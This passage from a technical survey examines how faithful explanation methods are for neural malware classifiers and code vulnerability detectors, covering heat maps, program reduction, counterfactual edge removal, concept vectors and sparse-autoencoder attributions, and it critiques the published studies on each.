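The same team did edit executables in another study. Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti (2025), in *The Road Less Traveled*, trained a smaller network on VX-Zoo and compared HiResCAM, SHAP and occlusion. They then altered the files in two ways. One tool "morphed" them by replacing instructions with equivalent ones, and UPX packed them. Neither change is meant to affect what the program does when it runs. These are the F1 scores:

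| Test files | Trained on original files | Trained with some packed and morphed copies |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.8% | 87.7% |
| Morphed | 84.7% | 85.2% |
| Packed | 35.7% | 51.1% |

Morphing hardly changed the maps, but packing moved the highlighting from the top of the picture towards the bottom. Brosolo and colleagues explain that UPX rewrites the headers and sections but copies the overlay unchanged, so the network relies on the one part it still recognises. The explanation fits, though changing only the overlay would have tested it more directly. UPX could pack only about a quarter of the files, and none from four of the families, so part of the fall in F1 may come from the different mix of files.

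Neither edit shows whether the network had learned to respond only to the picture's overall texture or to recognise what the instructions do. A network that responded only to texture would withstand morphing, because replacing a few instructions barely alters the texture, but so would one that recognised what the instructions do. Both would fail on packed files, where the instructions are compressed. The researchers favour texture, which is more likely because so little of a single instruction survives in the picture.

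They are less cautious about the headers, and say "with confidence" that the network focuses on objectively interesting areas, because human analysts also study headers. That overlap makes the maps plausible but doesn't show that they are faithful to the network. The explainers' results also differed at times. For Elkern, HiResCAM highlighted the top and bottom of the picture, while occlusion highlighted no distinct area. For Lamer, none of the three showed a consistent pattern, although the network classified that family reasonably well.

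### Eight pictures of the same bytes

A file's bytes can be arranged into a picture in ways other than row by row. Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026), in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, compared eight ways of drawing 17,000 files, 1,000 from each of 17 families. They trained a separate MobileNetV2, a small image network, on each kind of picture. The pictures were 224 by 224 pixels and used only the first 50,176 bytes of each file, so the networks received nothing from later in the file.

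The faithfulness score is the insertion score minus the deletion score, averaged over 200 files. The stability measure is the rank correlation between a picture's heat maps before and after slight noise is added to the picture, calculated for 50 pictures of each kind.

| Picture | What it shows | Accuracy | Faithfulness score | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Byte values in rows | 0.592 | 0.056 | 0.934 |
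| Byteclass | Types of byte in rows | 0.536 | 0.118 | 0.944 |
| Entropy Hilbert | Randomness of nearby bytes, along a winding path | 0.688 | 0.121 | 0.818 |
| Byteclass Hilbert | Types of byte, along the same path | 0.433 | 0.053 | 0.917 |
| HIT | Entropy and byte type combined as colours | 0.532 | 0.095 | 0.889 |
| Bigram Cartesian | How often each pair of byte values occurs | 0.601 | 0.106 | 0.835 |
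| Bigram Polar | The same counts arranged around a centre | 0.609 | 0.229 | 0.687 |
| Spiral | Bytes reordered by estimated importance | 0.489 | 0.081 | 0.547 |

In this comparison, the two most accurate networks also have the two highest faithfulness scores, and the rank correlation between accuracy and faithfulness is 0.79. Bhavikatti and Stamp nevertheless conclude that the two "do not coincide", and their discussion places Bigram Polar seventh for accuracy, although it is second here. Some correlation is expected because the faithfulness score uses the probability of the correct family. A network that gives that family a low probability even on the full picture is unlikely to get a high insertion score.

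They also describe the stability ranking as nearly the inverse of the faithfulness ranking, but the rank correlation is only −0.33, and Byteclass ranks first for stability and third for faithfulness. The results include no random maps, so it is unclear whether the 0.056 for greyscale pictures is better than chance.

The choice of picture also changes what a highlighted cell means. In a greyscale picture of this size, a cell covers 1,024 bytes in 32 runs. A Hilbert curve picture places the bytes along a winding path that keeps nearby bytes close together, so a cell contains fewer and longer runs. In a 256-by-256 picture with an 8-by-8 grid, each cell would be a single run of 1,024 bytes. The bigram pictures don't show where bytes occur in the file. Each of the 49 cells in the Cartesian version represents about 1,340 of the 65,536 possible byte pairs. Bhavikatti and Stamp didn't trace any highlighted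 areas back to sections of the program.

They found almost no difference between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, and suggest that the small 7-by-7 grid may be the reason. The design of the network is a better explanation. Its next step after the last convolutional layer is to average each feature map, so if $z_k$ is the average of the $Z$ cells $A^k_{ij}$, then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k}.$$

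The slope is the same in every cell of a feature map, so averaging the slopes changes nothing. After rescaling, the two methods give the same map for any grid size, so their close agreement is not evidence that either map is right.

In another experiment, a classifier that used only measurements from the maps and the highlighted parts of the pictures identified the correct family 29.4 per cent of the time, against 5.9 per cent by chance. Bhavikatti and Stamp infer that the maps contain information about the family. However, they computed each map for the file's true family, so the map may reflect the label used to compute it. Most of the measurements also describe the texture of the original picture.

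### Covering the highlighted areas

If a heat map marks what a network relies on, covering the highlighted areas during training should do more harm than covering others. Ebrahimi, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *CAM-Guided Saliency Cutout and Image-Based Malware Classification*, tried to use this idea to improve training. They took greyscale pictures from the same 17 families and added copies of each training picture with a black square over part of the image. They used HiResCAM maps from an earlier network to place the square. They repeated the experiment with CIFAR-100 photographs, using a ResNet18 network for both.

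These are the average accuracies over three runs with four extra copies of each picture and squares covering 30 per cent of the area:

| Square covers | Malware pictures | CIFAR-100 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no extra copies) | 72.8% | 62.7% |
| A random area | 71.6% | 54.0% |
| An area with low scores | 71.4% | 60.0% |
| An area with high scores | 69.5% | 47.3% |

For photographs, accuracy was almost 13 percentage points lower with high-scored areas covered than with low-scored areas covered. For malware the difference was about 2 points, and accuracy was no higher with low-scored areas covered than with random ones covered. The contrast was similar with smaller squares. Either the maps are less accurate for malware, or the evidence for a family is spread too widely through the file for one square to hide. The test of either explanation is indirect because the training set still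 included the uncovered pictures.

Ebrahimi and colleagues warn that highlighted areas in malware may reflect byte layout, packed content or padding. They propose masks that follow the program's sections but have not tested them.

### Networks that read the bytes directly

Some classifiers read a file's bytes in order instead of converting them to an image, so an explainer can score each byte separately. These classifiers distinguish malware from harmless software, so their maps bear on a different question from the maps for malware families.

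Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, applied Integrated Gradients to a version of the MalConv network that reads up to a megabyte of a file. For the baseline, they chose an empty file made only of padding over a file of zeros, because the network gave the zeros a 20 per cent chance of being malware. In the example they show, the `.text` section had a large effect, but the main headers had a larger one. Parts of the DOS header, which modern Windows mostly ignores, also had high scores. They conclude that MalConv relies mostly on headers and may have learned a spurious correlation.

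The DOS header scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Every Windows program begins with the letters `MZ`, so these letters can't help distinguish malware from harmless files. Integrated Gradients can still give them credit, because it explains how the classifier's output differs from its output for an empty baseline, which doesn't contain them, rather than for an ordinary program.

Coull and Gardner (2019), in *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*, reached a different conclusion about a deeper network that reads the first 100 kilobytes of a file. They trained three versions and recorded where the first layer responded most strongly in 4,000 files. In the version trained on the least data, the strongest responses to malware were concentrated in the headers. In a version trained on more data with dropout, which randomly switches off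 units during training, the strongest responses were spread through the file. That version did worst on new files, with an F1 of 0.869 against 0.943 for the version that concentrated on headers. Header reliance therefore depends on training and doesn't necessarily make a classifier less accurate.

Coull and Gardner applied GradientSHAP, which combines Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and SHAP, to six ransomware files to identify what mattered to the final output. They then matched the highlighted bytes to the disassembled program. In two versions of the network, a checksum of zero counted towards a malware classification. Many malware files have an incorrect checksum, though a checksum of zero isn't malicious in itself. The lack of a digital signature was also important.

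One highlighted area, the Rich header, contains encrypted details about how the program was built. Its bytes are effectively random, so the network can't have learned their values. Coull and Gardner believe the network detects whether the header is present, because only Microsoft's linker adds it and much malware comes from other tools. Running the network on a copy of the file without the Rich header could test this conjecture.

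They attribute the contrast with MalConv to their network's greater depth and larger training set, but the choice of baseline may also contribute. GradientSHAP compared each file with real programs, which all begin with `MZ`, so it assigns those letters no attribution merely for being present. Running the same explainer with the same baseline on both networks would show how much of the contrast remains.

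### Family, packer or layout

When the same area is highlighted throughout a family, the cause may be shared malicious code, but it may equally be a shared packer, compiler or file layout. In ten of VX-Zoo's 15 families, at least 84 per cent of the files are packed, and in five families all of them are. Packing can't be the whole explanation, since the networks usually distinguish even the fully packed families. But the best network had trouble separating Elkern, Vtflooder and Alman, and every Elkern and Vtflooder file is packed with UPX.

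Studies of classifiers that use lists of file properties instead of pictures report similar results. Mohammed (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, found that the classifiers' most important features were mostly traces of packing, header data and fragments of text, not malicious behaviour. According to *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023), features from headers, sections and strings matter more for packed files, perhaps because common packers leave parts of the file untouched. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) describes a large study in which models could still separate malicious from harmless packed files, provided that the training data properly represented the packers.

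File size and near-copies may matter too. *The Road Less Traveled* notes that flooders, programs that overwhelm online services, are usually small and so produce small pictures. Resizing stretches or shrinks their texture differently from that of larger files. Files within the VB, Nimnul and Vtflooder families barely differ, so a random split puts near-copies of the training files into the test set, and a network can recognise those by almost any detail. Some families also come from a single year. All 275 Inject files, for example, are from 2017.

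These explanations predict different results. If the maps reflect a packer, files from different families that used the same packer should have similar maps, and maps within a family should change when the packer does. The packing experiment in *The Road Less Traveled* supports the second prediction, although packing changes the headers, sections and file size all at once. Appending blank bytes to a file would change its size and the proportions of its image, but not the program's instructions. If that moved the highlighting or changed the predicted family, the network could hardly be relying on the malicious code alone.

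## From a highlighted region to a named feature

Suppose the heat map of `save_name` depends on the trained weights, and deleting the highlighted `strcpy` line clears the detector's warning. The network may still be responding to the name `strcpy`, to a call in that position, to an argument called `buf`, to a terse coding style or to the function's length. Deleting the line changes several of these at once, and the map can look the same whichever one the network is using. Finding out which property matters (premise 3) requires changing one property, keeping the others fixed and rerunning the network. Repeating the test on other functions shows whether the result holds there (premise 4).

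### Flaws that no token marks

A heat map over tokens represents a missing check badly, because the check has no tokens to colour. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection*, describe a real case from the video library FFmpeg. The code uses `strtoll` to read the size of the next chunk of data from a web server's reply, and never checks whether the number is negative. A later line uses `FFMIN`, which returns the smaller of two numbers, to decide how much to write. A negative chunk size makes that amount negative, and the write can then overflow the buffer. A map that highlights `strtoll` would be equally consistent with a network that detects the missing check and one that has only learned to associate `strtoll` with vulnerable functions.

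A mismatch between two lines is also hard to show. An array of 50 characters is harmless and so is a copy of 100 characters, but copying 100 characters into that array is an overflow. If $f(s, n)$ is a detector's score for an array of size $s$ and a copy of length $n$, the pair score for these two numbers is

$$f(50, 100) - f(100, 100) - f(50, 50) + f(100, 50).$$

A network that compares the two numbers scores 1 for the overflow and 0 for the other three programs, so the result is 1. Another network might add 0.5 for a small array and 0.5 for a long copy. It also scores 1 for the overflow, but the result is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0. An explainer could assign 0.5 to each number in both networks, so the difference might appear only in the scores for the four programs. A network that had memorised the pair "50 and 100" would also get a result of 1, but testing other sizes, such as 200 and 300,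 would reveal the memorisation.

Sometimes the deciding code lies outside the function. If every caller of `save_name` limits names to 20 characters, nothing overflows, but a detector that reads one function at a time has no access to that limit. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, drew 100 functions at random from each of the BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul collections. Two security researchers labelled each function as vulnerable or secure and noted whether each vulnerability depended on such context. They agreed on 98 per cent of the decisions about context, but on only 82 per cent of those about whether a function was vulnerable, which is the label a detector is meant to learn.

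### Edits that change one thing at a time

Some edits don't change a program's behaviour, such as renaming a variable everywhere it occurs, adding or removing dead code (code whose result is never used), or swapping two statements that don't depend on each other. If one of these edits changes the network's verdict, the network is responding at least partly to something other than the flaw. An edit that repairs the flaw should change the verdict.

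The table shows how five imaginary networks classify versions of `save_name`. Each network flags functions that have the property at the top of its column. The original version has five lines, including the header and the closing brace.

| Version of `save_name` | Contains `strcpy` | Has a variable called `buf` | Fewer than six lines | `strcpy` but no `strlen` | Unchecked copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
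| Original | flags | flags | flags | flags | flags |
| Variables renamed | flags | clears | flags | flags | flags |
| One-line loop instead of `strcpy` | clears | flags | flags | clears | flags |
| One dead statement added | flags | flags | clears | flags | flags |
| Length check before the copy | flags | flags | clears | clears | clears |
| Same check after the copy | flags | flags | clears | clears | flags |

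The loop is `for (int i = 0; (buf[i] = name[i]); i++);`, which copies the string just as `strcpy` does. Only the network in the last column classifies every version correctly.

Adding the length check is a weaker test than it seems, because it clears the warning in three of the networks, including one that only counts lines and another that only detects `strlen`. The version with the check after the copy distinguishes these two from the third. It has the same tokens and number of lines as the repaired version, but the overflow happens before the check runs.

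To test whether position matters, someone could add an unrelated declaration below the `strcpy` call and then move it above. This shifts `strcpy` down one line without changing the code's length or behaviour. None of the three original statements can be moved safely, because each uses the result of the one before it.

Real networks do fail on such edits. Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, show a graph network with an F1 of 99 per cent that correctly flags this code:

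```c
int a = 93;
char arr[55];
arr[a] = 'X';
return 0;
```

The write is outside the array, which has only 55 elements. When Suneja and colleagues added `a = 43;` after the write, the network labelled the code safe. The new line is dead code, but 43 would have been a valid index. The network may therefore respond to a small enough number regardless of when the program assigns it. Adding `a = 88;` instead would test that guess.

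In an example from Wang and colleagues, code2vec, a network that predicts the names of Java methods, correctly named a method `factorial`. After they swapped the two sides of a multiplication, the right name was not among its top five predictions.

Editing one function tests premise 3 for that function only. Testing premise 4 requires a varied set of functions, and clustering many heat maps can help to choose them. If a network correctly classified every version of 100 randomly chosen functions, we could be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 per cent of functions from the same source. Functions from another source would need their own test. Some detectors did very well on the usual repairs from a collection but kept flagging most of Cheng and colleagues' hand-patched functions from the same collection.

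### Shrinking a program until the verdict changes

Unlike these edits, prediction-preserving reduction doesn't require a hypothesis to test. A program searches for a small piece of the input that still gets the same prediction. Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, took the search from delta debugging, which programmers use to shrink an input that crashes their software.

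Suppose a detector flags any code that contains both a small array and `strcpy`, and the input has four statements: `char buf[24];`, `count++;`, `strcpy(buf, name);` and `log_entry(buf);`. The search runs as follows:

1. Split the statements into two halves and run the detector on each. It flags neither, because the array and the copy are in different halves.
2. Split them into four single statements. The detector flags none of these either, so try leaving out one statement at a time. The warning survives without `count++;`, so discard that statement.
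3. Do the same with the remaining three. Only `log_entry(buf);` can go.
4. Try each of the last two statements alone. The detector flags neither, so the search ends with the array and the copy.

The result is 1-minimal, which means removing any single part changes the prediction. A smaller piece may still exist, because the search doesn't try every combination.

Rabin and colleagues applied this to code2vec and an Android method called `onCreate`. The original calls `super.onCreate(savedInstanceState)` and sets up the screen with `setContentView`. A programmer could recognise it from either call, or from the word `super`, which marks a call to the parent class's version of a method. The search removed single characters until the method was reduced to `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`, and code2vec still predicted `onCreate` with a score of 0.79. The network therefore needed neither the Android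 calls nor the word `super`. A heat map that highlighted the line with `super` could easily have led a reader to think the network understood inheritance.

They also reduced programs for three other networks. Code2seq predicts method names as well, and the other two, a recurrent network and a transformer, look for places where a programmer used the wrong variable. On average the search removed 62 per cent of the tokens for code2vec, 61 per cent for code2seq, 94 per cent for the recurrent network and 89 per cent for the transformer. The last two figures leave out the variable names, which the task requires. Programs shrank about as much when the prediction was wrong (64.8 per cent) as when it was correct (62.9 per cent).

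The method-naming figures are weaker evidence about the networks than they appear, because those networks accept only valid Java. For code2vec, the search generated an average of 351 shortened candidates per method. Only 37 were valid, and about 34 of those kept the prediction, so Java's grammar seems to have determined where the shrinking stopped more than the network did.

Rabin and colleagues also compared the remaining tokens with an equal number of tokens that had the highest attention weights. The average overlap was 64 per cent for code2vec, 73 per cent for code2seq and 86 per cent for the transformer. The transformer's figure may be high partly because every variable name had to stay.

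### Whether the reduced program still has the bug

Suneja and colleagues used the same search to test whether vulnerability detectors respond to vulnerabilities. They started from a function that the detector had correctly flagged and removed tokens as long as the warning remained. Every intermediate version had to compile and contain either the original bug or no bug. They then checked the final version, mostly with Infer, a tool that looks for bugs without running the code. If the final version no longer contained the bug, the detector's warning did not depend on it.

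Their measure, signal-aware recall, differs from ordinary recall in that it counts a flagged function only if its reduced version still contains the bug:

$$\text{signal-aware recall} = \frac{\text{flagged functions that keep their bug after reduction}}{\text{all vulnerable functions}}.$$

They trained three networks on each of three collections. The programs in s-bAbI and Juliet are artificial, and the GitHub functions come from five open-source projects. Each cell gives recall and then signal-aware recall, in per cent:

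| | Convolutional network | Recurrent network | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI | 95.4 → 58.4 | 95.9 → 59.6 | 99.7 → 62.7 |
| Juliet | 99.9 → 77.0 | 98.6 → 76.0 | 99.9 → 76.8 |
| GitHub | 54.9 → 46.2 | 61.8 → 52.4 | 69.8 → 60.8 |

In one Juliet function, a loop copies 11 characters into an array with room for 10. The convolutional network still flagged a reduced version in which the loop is empty, so it does not need the copying statement. But the reduced version still creates one array of size `10` and another of size `10+1`, so the network may be responding to part of the real flaw. Signal-aware recall does not distinguish this possibility from a response to something irrelevant.

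The measure can also count a detector as signal-aware when it isn't. Suppose a detector flags any code with the name `strcpy`. Reduction can't remove `char buf[24];` from `save_name`, because the copy would no longer compile. The final version therefore keeps the array, the copy and the overflow, and the detector counts as signal-aware. Testing it on the version of `save_name` with a length check would reveal the problem, because the detector would flag that version too. Suneja and colleagues call their figures an upper bound. For the convolutional network on Juliet, 476 of the 3,775 correctly flagged functions could not be reduced because they needed Windows files that the test machine lacked. By the definition, these functions keep their bugs, which would account for almost 13 of the 77 points.

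Suneja and colleagues found that the three networks were signal-aware on nearly the same functions, with an overlap of 91 per cent on s-bAbI and 97 per cent on Juliet. This surprised them because the networks' designs are so different, and they concluded that all three had learned the same peculiarities of the data. The compiler may also explain the overlap, since it put the same limits on what the search could delete for all three networks. On Juliet, the average program shrank by 38.8 or 38.9 per cent for every network. Applying the same procedure to a stand-in "detector" that flags everything would show how much of the result comes from the compiler.

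In the follow-up paper *Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection*, Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues (2021) added reduced programs to the training data and labelled each according to whether it still had its bug. Signal awareness rose by a factor of up to 4.8. Presenting simple programs before complex ones raised it by up to 32 per cent. The reduced programs are useful training data because a program with the bug and one without it may differ by only a few tokens. But this also trains the detector on reduced programs in general, so some of the gain may be specific to this test. Testing the detector on ordinary programs with and without a length check would be fairer.

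### Sufficient and necessary parts

A reduced program is enough to produce the prediction, but the prediction may not depend on it. If a detector flags any function that contains `strcpy` or `sprintf`, and a function contains both, reduction keeps one of them, more or less by chance. Deleting that call from the original function doesn't remove the warning, because the other call is still there. Wang and colleagues make this criticism of Rabin and colleagues' method, and report that removing the parts the method finds hardly ever changes the prediction.

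WheaCha therefore looks for the smallest set of tokens that meets two conditions: the network makes the same prediction from the set alone, and a different prediction from the program without the set. Wang and colleagues call this set the wheat. Their search tries single statements, then pairs, then triples, until some meet both conditions. It then removes pieces of those statements. If a name can't be removed, the search replaces it with a word the network has never seen, to check whether that particular name matters or only that some name is there.

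In the two-call example, WheaCha's two conditions don't distinguish a detector that accepts either call from one that requires both. The wheat is both calls in each case, because removing only one doesn't clear the first detector's warning and neither is enough alone for the second. Integrated Gradients also gives the same result for both rules. Simple reduction does separate them, since it keeps one call for the first detector and two for the second.

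Wang and colleagues applied the method to four networks that predict method names, find misused variables or write documentation. The wheat never exceeded 15 tokens and averaged between 6 and 10. In 49 to 78 per cent of cases, depending on the network and the data, it consisted only of names. Two of the networks also receive links that show how values move through the program, but these appeared in the wheat in fewer than 3 per cent of cases. To check whether the search had missed a smaller set, the researchers tried every possible one for 79,208 programs and found none that worked. These results are consistent with networks relying on a few words, though none of the four is a vulnerability detector.

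Heat maps often fail to pick out all of the wheat. The 10 per cent of tokens with the highest Integrated Gradients scores contained all of it in only 2 to 8 per cent of programs. The figures for SHAP were similar, and those for attention weights were 38 to 53 per cent. Even the top 90 per cent by Integrated Gradients contained all the wheat in only 23 to 30 per cent of programs, so the method must often rank some of the wheat in the bottom 10 per cent. By comparison, a random 90 per cent of the tokens would contain a given set of eight about $0.9^8 \approx 43$ per cent of the time. The test is stricter than it looks, however, because the wheat can include brackets and semicolons, and a low score for one bracket may be enough to fail it.

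### Reduced programs are unusual inputs too

Reduction has the same weakness as a removal test, because it runs the network on inputs unlike its training data. `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}` is valid Java, but nobody writes code like that. As the search shortened this method, code2vec's score for `onCreate` fell from 1.0 to 0.46, then rose to 0.86 when the search deleted more characters. If each deletion only removed evidence for the name, the score could not have risen. Suneja and colleagues require every version to compile, which makes the inputs less strange, but an empty endless loop compiles and is still rare in real software.

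Wang and colleagues tested the objection by retraining the networks on an enlarged dataset. To build it, they generated programs from the training data, like those in their search, and recruited 458 students and 84 professional developers to check the labels. Two people judged each fragment, and it got a new label if either thought the original no longer fit. Wang and colleagues then ran both methods on the retrained networks. WheaCha found the same tokens as before in 92 to 97 per cent of programs, while Rabin and colleagues' method did so in 38 to 46 per cent.

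The second figure is a serious problem for simple reduction, at least as an account of one particular network. The first figure is less reassuring than it seems, because retraining taught the networks to give an approved fragment the label of the whole program, which is the behaviour that WheaCha looks for. Retraining could therefore have preserved the wheat even if the original networks had treated such fragments oddly. The added programs also came from WheaCha's search, so they probably resemble its inputs more closely than the other method's.

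Renaming a variable or adding a length check avoids most of this problem, because the result is still an ordinary program. Reduction is more useful for suggesting which property to test than for determining whether the classifier uses it.

### Cutting links in a program graph

Chu and colleagues look for the smallest change that clears a warning, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. Their method, CFExplainer, works on detectors that read a graph whose nodes are statements and whose edges show which statements affect which others. Let $A$ be the table of edges, with 1 for an edge and 0 for none, and let $M$ be a mask of numbers between 0 and 1. The method weakens edges by computing $\tilde A = A \odot M$, entry by entry, and adjusts $M$ to make

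$$\alpha\, P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \tilde A) + (1 - \alpha)\, D(\tilde A, A)$$

as small as possible. The first term rewards clearing the warning, and the second, in which $D$ measures the difference between the two graphs, rewards changing little. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance. CFExplainer then removes the eight edges with the lowest mask values and tries combinations of them to find smaller sets that also clear the warning.

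In the FFmpeg illustration, CFExplainer only has to cut the edge from the line that reads the chunk size to the line that calculates how much to write. This explanation identifies a relation between two lines, which a map over tokens can't show, and it directs a programmer close to where the check should be. But CFExplainer can only remove edges, so it can't test whether adding the check would change the detector's prediction. The altered graph also doesn't match any real program, because a line still uses the chunk size but no longer gets it from anywhere.

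Chu and colleagues tested four graph detectors on BigVul and compared CFExplainer with six other explainers. They counted an explanation as accurate if it included at least one line that the patch had deleted or changed:

| Detector | CFExplainer | Best of the six others |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 61.2% | 59.1% |
| GGNN | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| GIN | 60.1% | 54.9% |
| GraphConv | 53.8% | 53.1% |

The paper reports that CFExplainer improves on the six other methods by 12 to 28 per cent on average, but that average includes weak methods, and CFExplainer is clearly ahead of the best one only on GIN. Eight edges can touch up to 16 statements, so random edges would often include a changed line too, and the paper gives no figure for them. Removing the edges CFExplainer chose also cleared the warning more often than removing those chosen by the other methods. This is good evidence that the edges matter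 to the detector, but it is expected, since CFExplainer searches for edges with that effect.

The detectors were weak. Their accuracy was 71 to 72 per cent, and their precision and recall imply that about a third of the test functions were vulnerable, so labelling everything safe would have scored 67 per cent. Chu and colleagues recommend using CFExplainer with detectors that perform well, because a biased detector can spoil the explanation. That is sensible advice for a programmer who wants to fix a bug, but an auditor is looking for faults in the detector. A tiny change to the code that clears the warning without removing the vulnerability reveals such a fault.

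### When the layout is enough

A network could also use features other than names. In *Code2Snapshot*, Rabin and Alipour (2021) turned Java methods into pictures of their text and trained image networks to predict which of the ten most common names each method had. They then replaced every letter and digit with "x", so that `int i = 2;` became `xxx x = x;`, and trained new networks on the result. A ResNet's accuracy fell only from 83.8 to 83.1 per cent. Code2vec, which reads the real names, reached 85.0 per cent. With the 50 most common names from another collection, the ResNet's accuracy fell from 62.9 to 59.6 per cent.

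Replacing the characters raised accuracy from 46.3 to 75.5 per cent on a task of recognising ten kinds of algorithm, mostly for sorting. The dataset has only 1,000 programs, and the real names may have hindered classification more than they helped.

These results are grounds for caution in treating a highlighted word as the reason for a prediction, because the shape of the code alone may carry nearly as much information. They don't show that code2vec uses layout, or that the ResNet trained on readable text ignored the words, since new networks were trained on the "x" pictures. As with retraining after removal, the experiment measures what information the data contain. Rabin and Alipour also point out that a one-line method is probably a simple getter or setter, and that it is unclear whether layout would help with finding defects, which they did not test. Applying a formatter to `save_name`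 or changing its indentation would directly test whether one detector uses layout.

### Naming features inside the network

Other methods look for named properties in the numbers that the network computes between input and output. TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, starts with examples of a concept chosen by the user and examples without it. It records the values of one layer for both groups and fits a flat boundary between them. The direction $v$ that crosses the boundary towards the concept is the concept vector. If $h(x)$ is the layer's list of values for input $x$ and $f$ is the class score, then

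$$\nabla_h f\big(h(x)\big) \cdot v$$

is the rate at which the score rises when the layer's values move towards the concept. TCAV reports the share of the class's inputs for which this rate is positive.

This can separate networks that have identical token maps. Suppose a layer has two units, where $u_1$ is 1 if the code contains a copy call and $u_2$ is 1 if a length check comes before it. One detector computes $u_1$ and another computes $u_1 - u_2$. For the original `save_name` the units are (1, 0), so both detectors output 1, and both outputs come from the copy call. Take unchecked copies, with values (1, 0), as the concept and checked copies, with values (1, 1), as the contrast. The concept vector is then (0, −1). Moving in that direction leaves the first detector's score unchanged and raises the second's at a rate of 1, because only the second detector uses the length check.

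The result depends on the examples. A checked copy is usually a line longer than an unchecked one, so the concept vector may capture length instead of the check. Giving the unchecked group some functions that check after the copy would help separate the two. The user must also have thought of the concept in advance, as with the hospital tag.

Concept relevance propagation draws a separate heat map for each internal unit by running layer-wise relevance propagation and keeping only the relevance that passes through that unit. Researchers then name the unit by looking at inputs for which it was highly relevant. For the detector that computes $u_1 - u_2$, the map for $u_2$ on the repaired `save_name` could highlight the length check. On the original version, $u_2$ is 0 and has no relevance to pass back, so this method doesn't show the missing check either.

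A single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to pull these apart by rewriting a layer's values as a sum of many learned directions, of which only a few are active for any input:

$$h(x) \approx b + \sum_i a_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is a direction and $a_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, which is 0 for most features. People or other models usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, object that this shows the contexts in which a feature is active, but not what causes the activity or what the activity causes. Naming a feature therefore raises the same problem as naming a highlighted region. If a feature is active on a hundred functions with unchecked `strcpy` calls, someone still has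 to test whether it responds to the missing check or to the name `strcpy`, and could do so with the same edits to `save_name`.

Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether attributions to such features predict the effect of changing them. They used GPT-2 Small, an old language model, and an autoencoder that splits one of the model's layers into 32,768 features. They trained two classifiers to predict from these features whether a film review is positive, and computed each feature's attribution with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. They then steered the language model by raising one feature at a time, and measured the change in its preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful".

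For 116 features, these are the rank correlations between the attributions and the effects of steering:

| | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, all three explainers | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Small network, SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Small network, Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Small network, gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

The three explainers give identical results for the linear classifier because their formulas are the same in that case. Correlations of 0.26 to 0.28 are better than chance, but a ranking that weak is a poor guide to which feature to change. None of the correlations for direction differs reliably from 0, so the attributions did not predict whether raising a feature would make the model more positive or more negative. On the small network the explainers agreed with one another much better, with correlations of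 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between explainers does not prove that they are right.

However, the attributions explain the added classifiers, while the steering changes GPT-2. A feature may help a classifier judge reviews but have little influence on GPT-2's next-word predictions, so an attribution could be faithful to the classifier and still fail this test. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this mismatch deliberately, because people use such attributions to learn about the language model. Their study also covers only one model, one layer and one task, and none of the correlations was reliable when they repeated the test with random samples of 20 features.

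They also edited sentences so that they knew the source of the change. In some they added a clause that expressed an opinion, and in others they deleted the only word that did. They then checked how often a feature whose activity had changed got a higher score than one whose activity had not, which would happen half the time by chance. With SHAP, it happened 79 per cent of the time for added clauses but 52 per cent for deleted words, even though GPT-2's preference had moved in the expected direction in 77 per cent of the deletion pairs. Similarly, the absence of a length check in a program can change a classifier's output, but an attribution computed on the remaining code may not reveal it.
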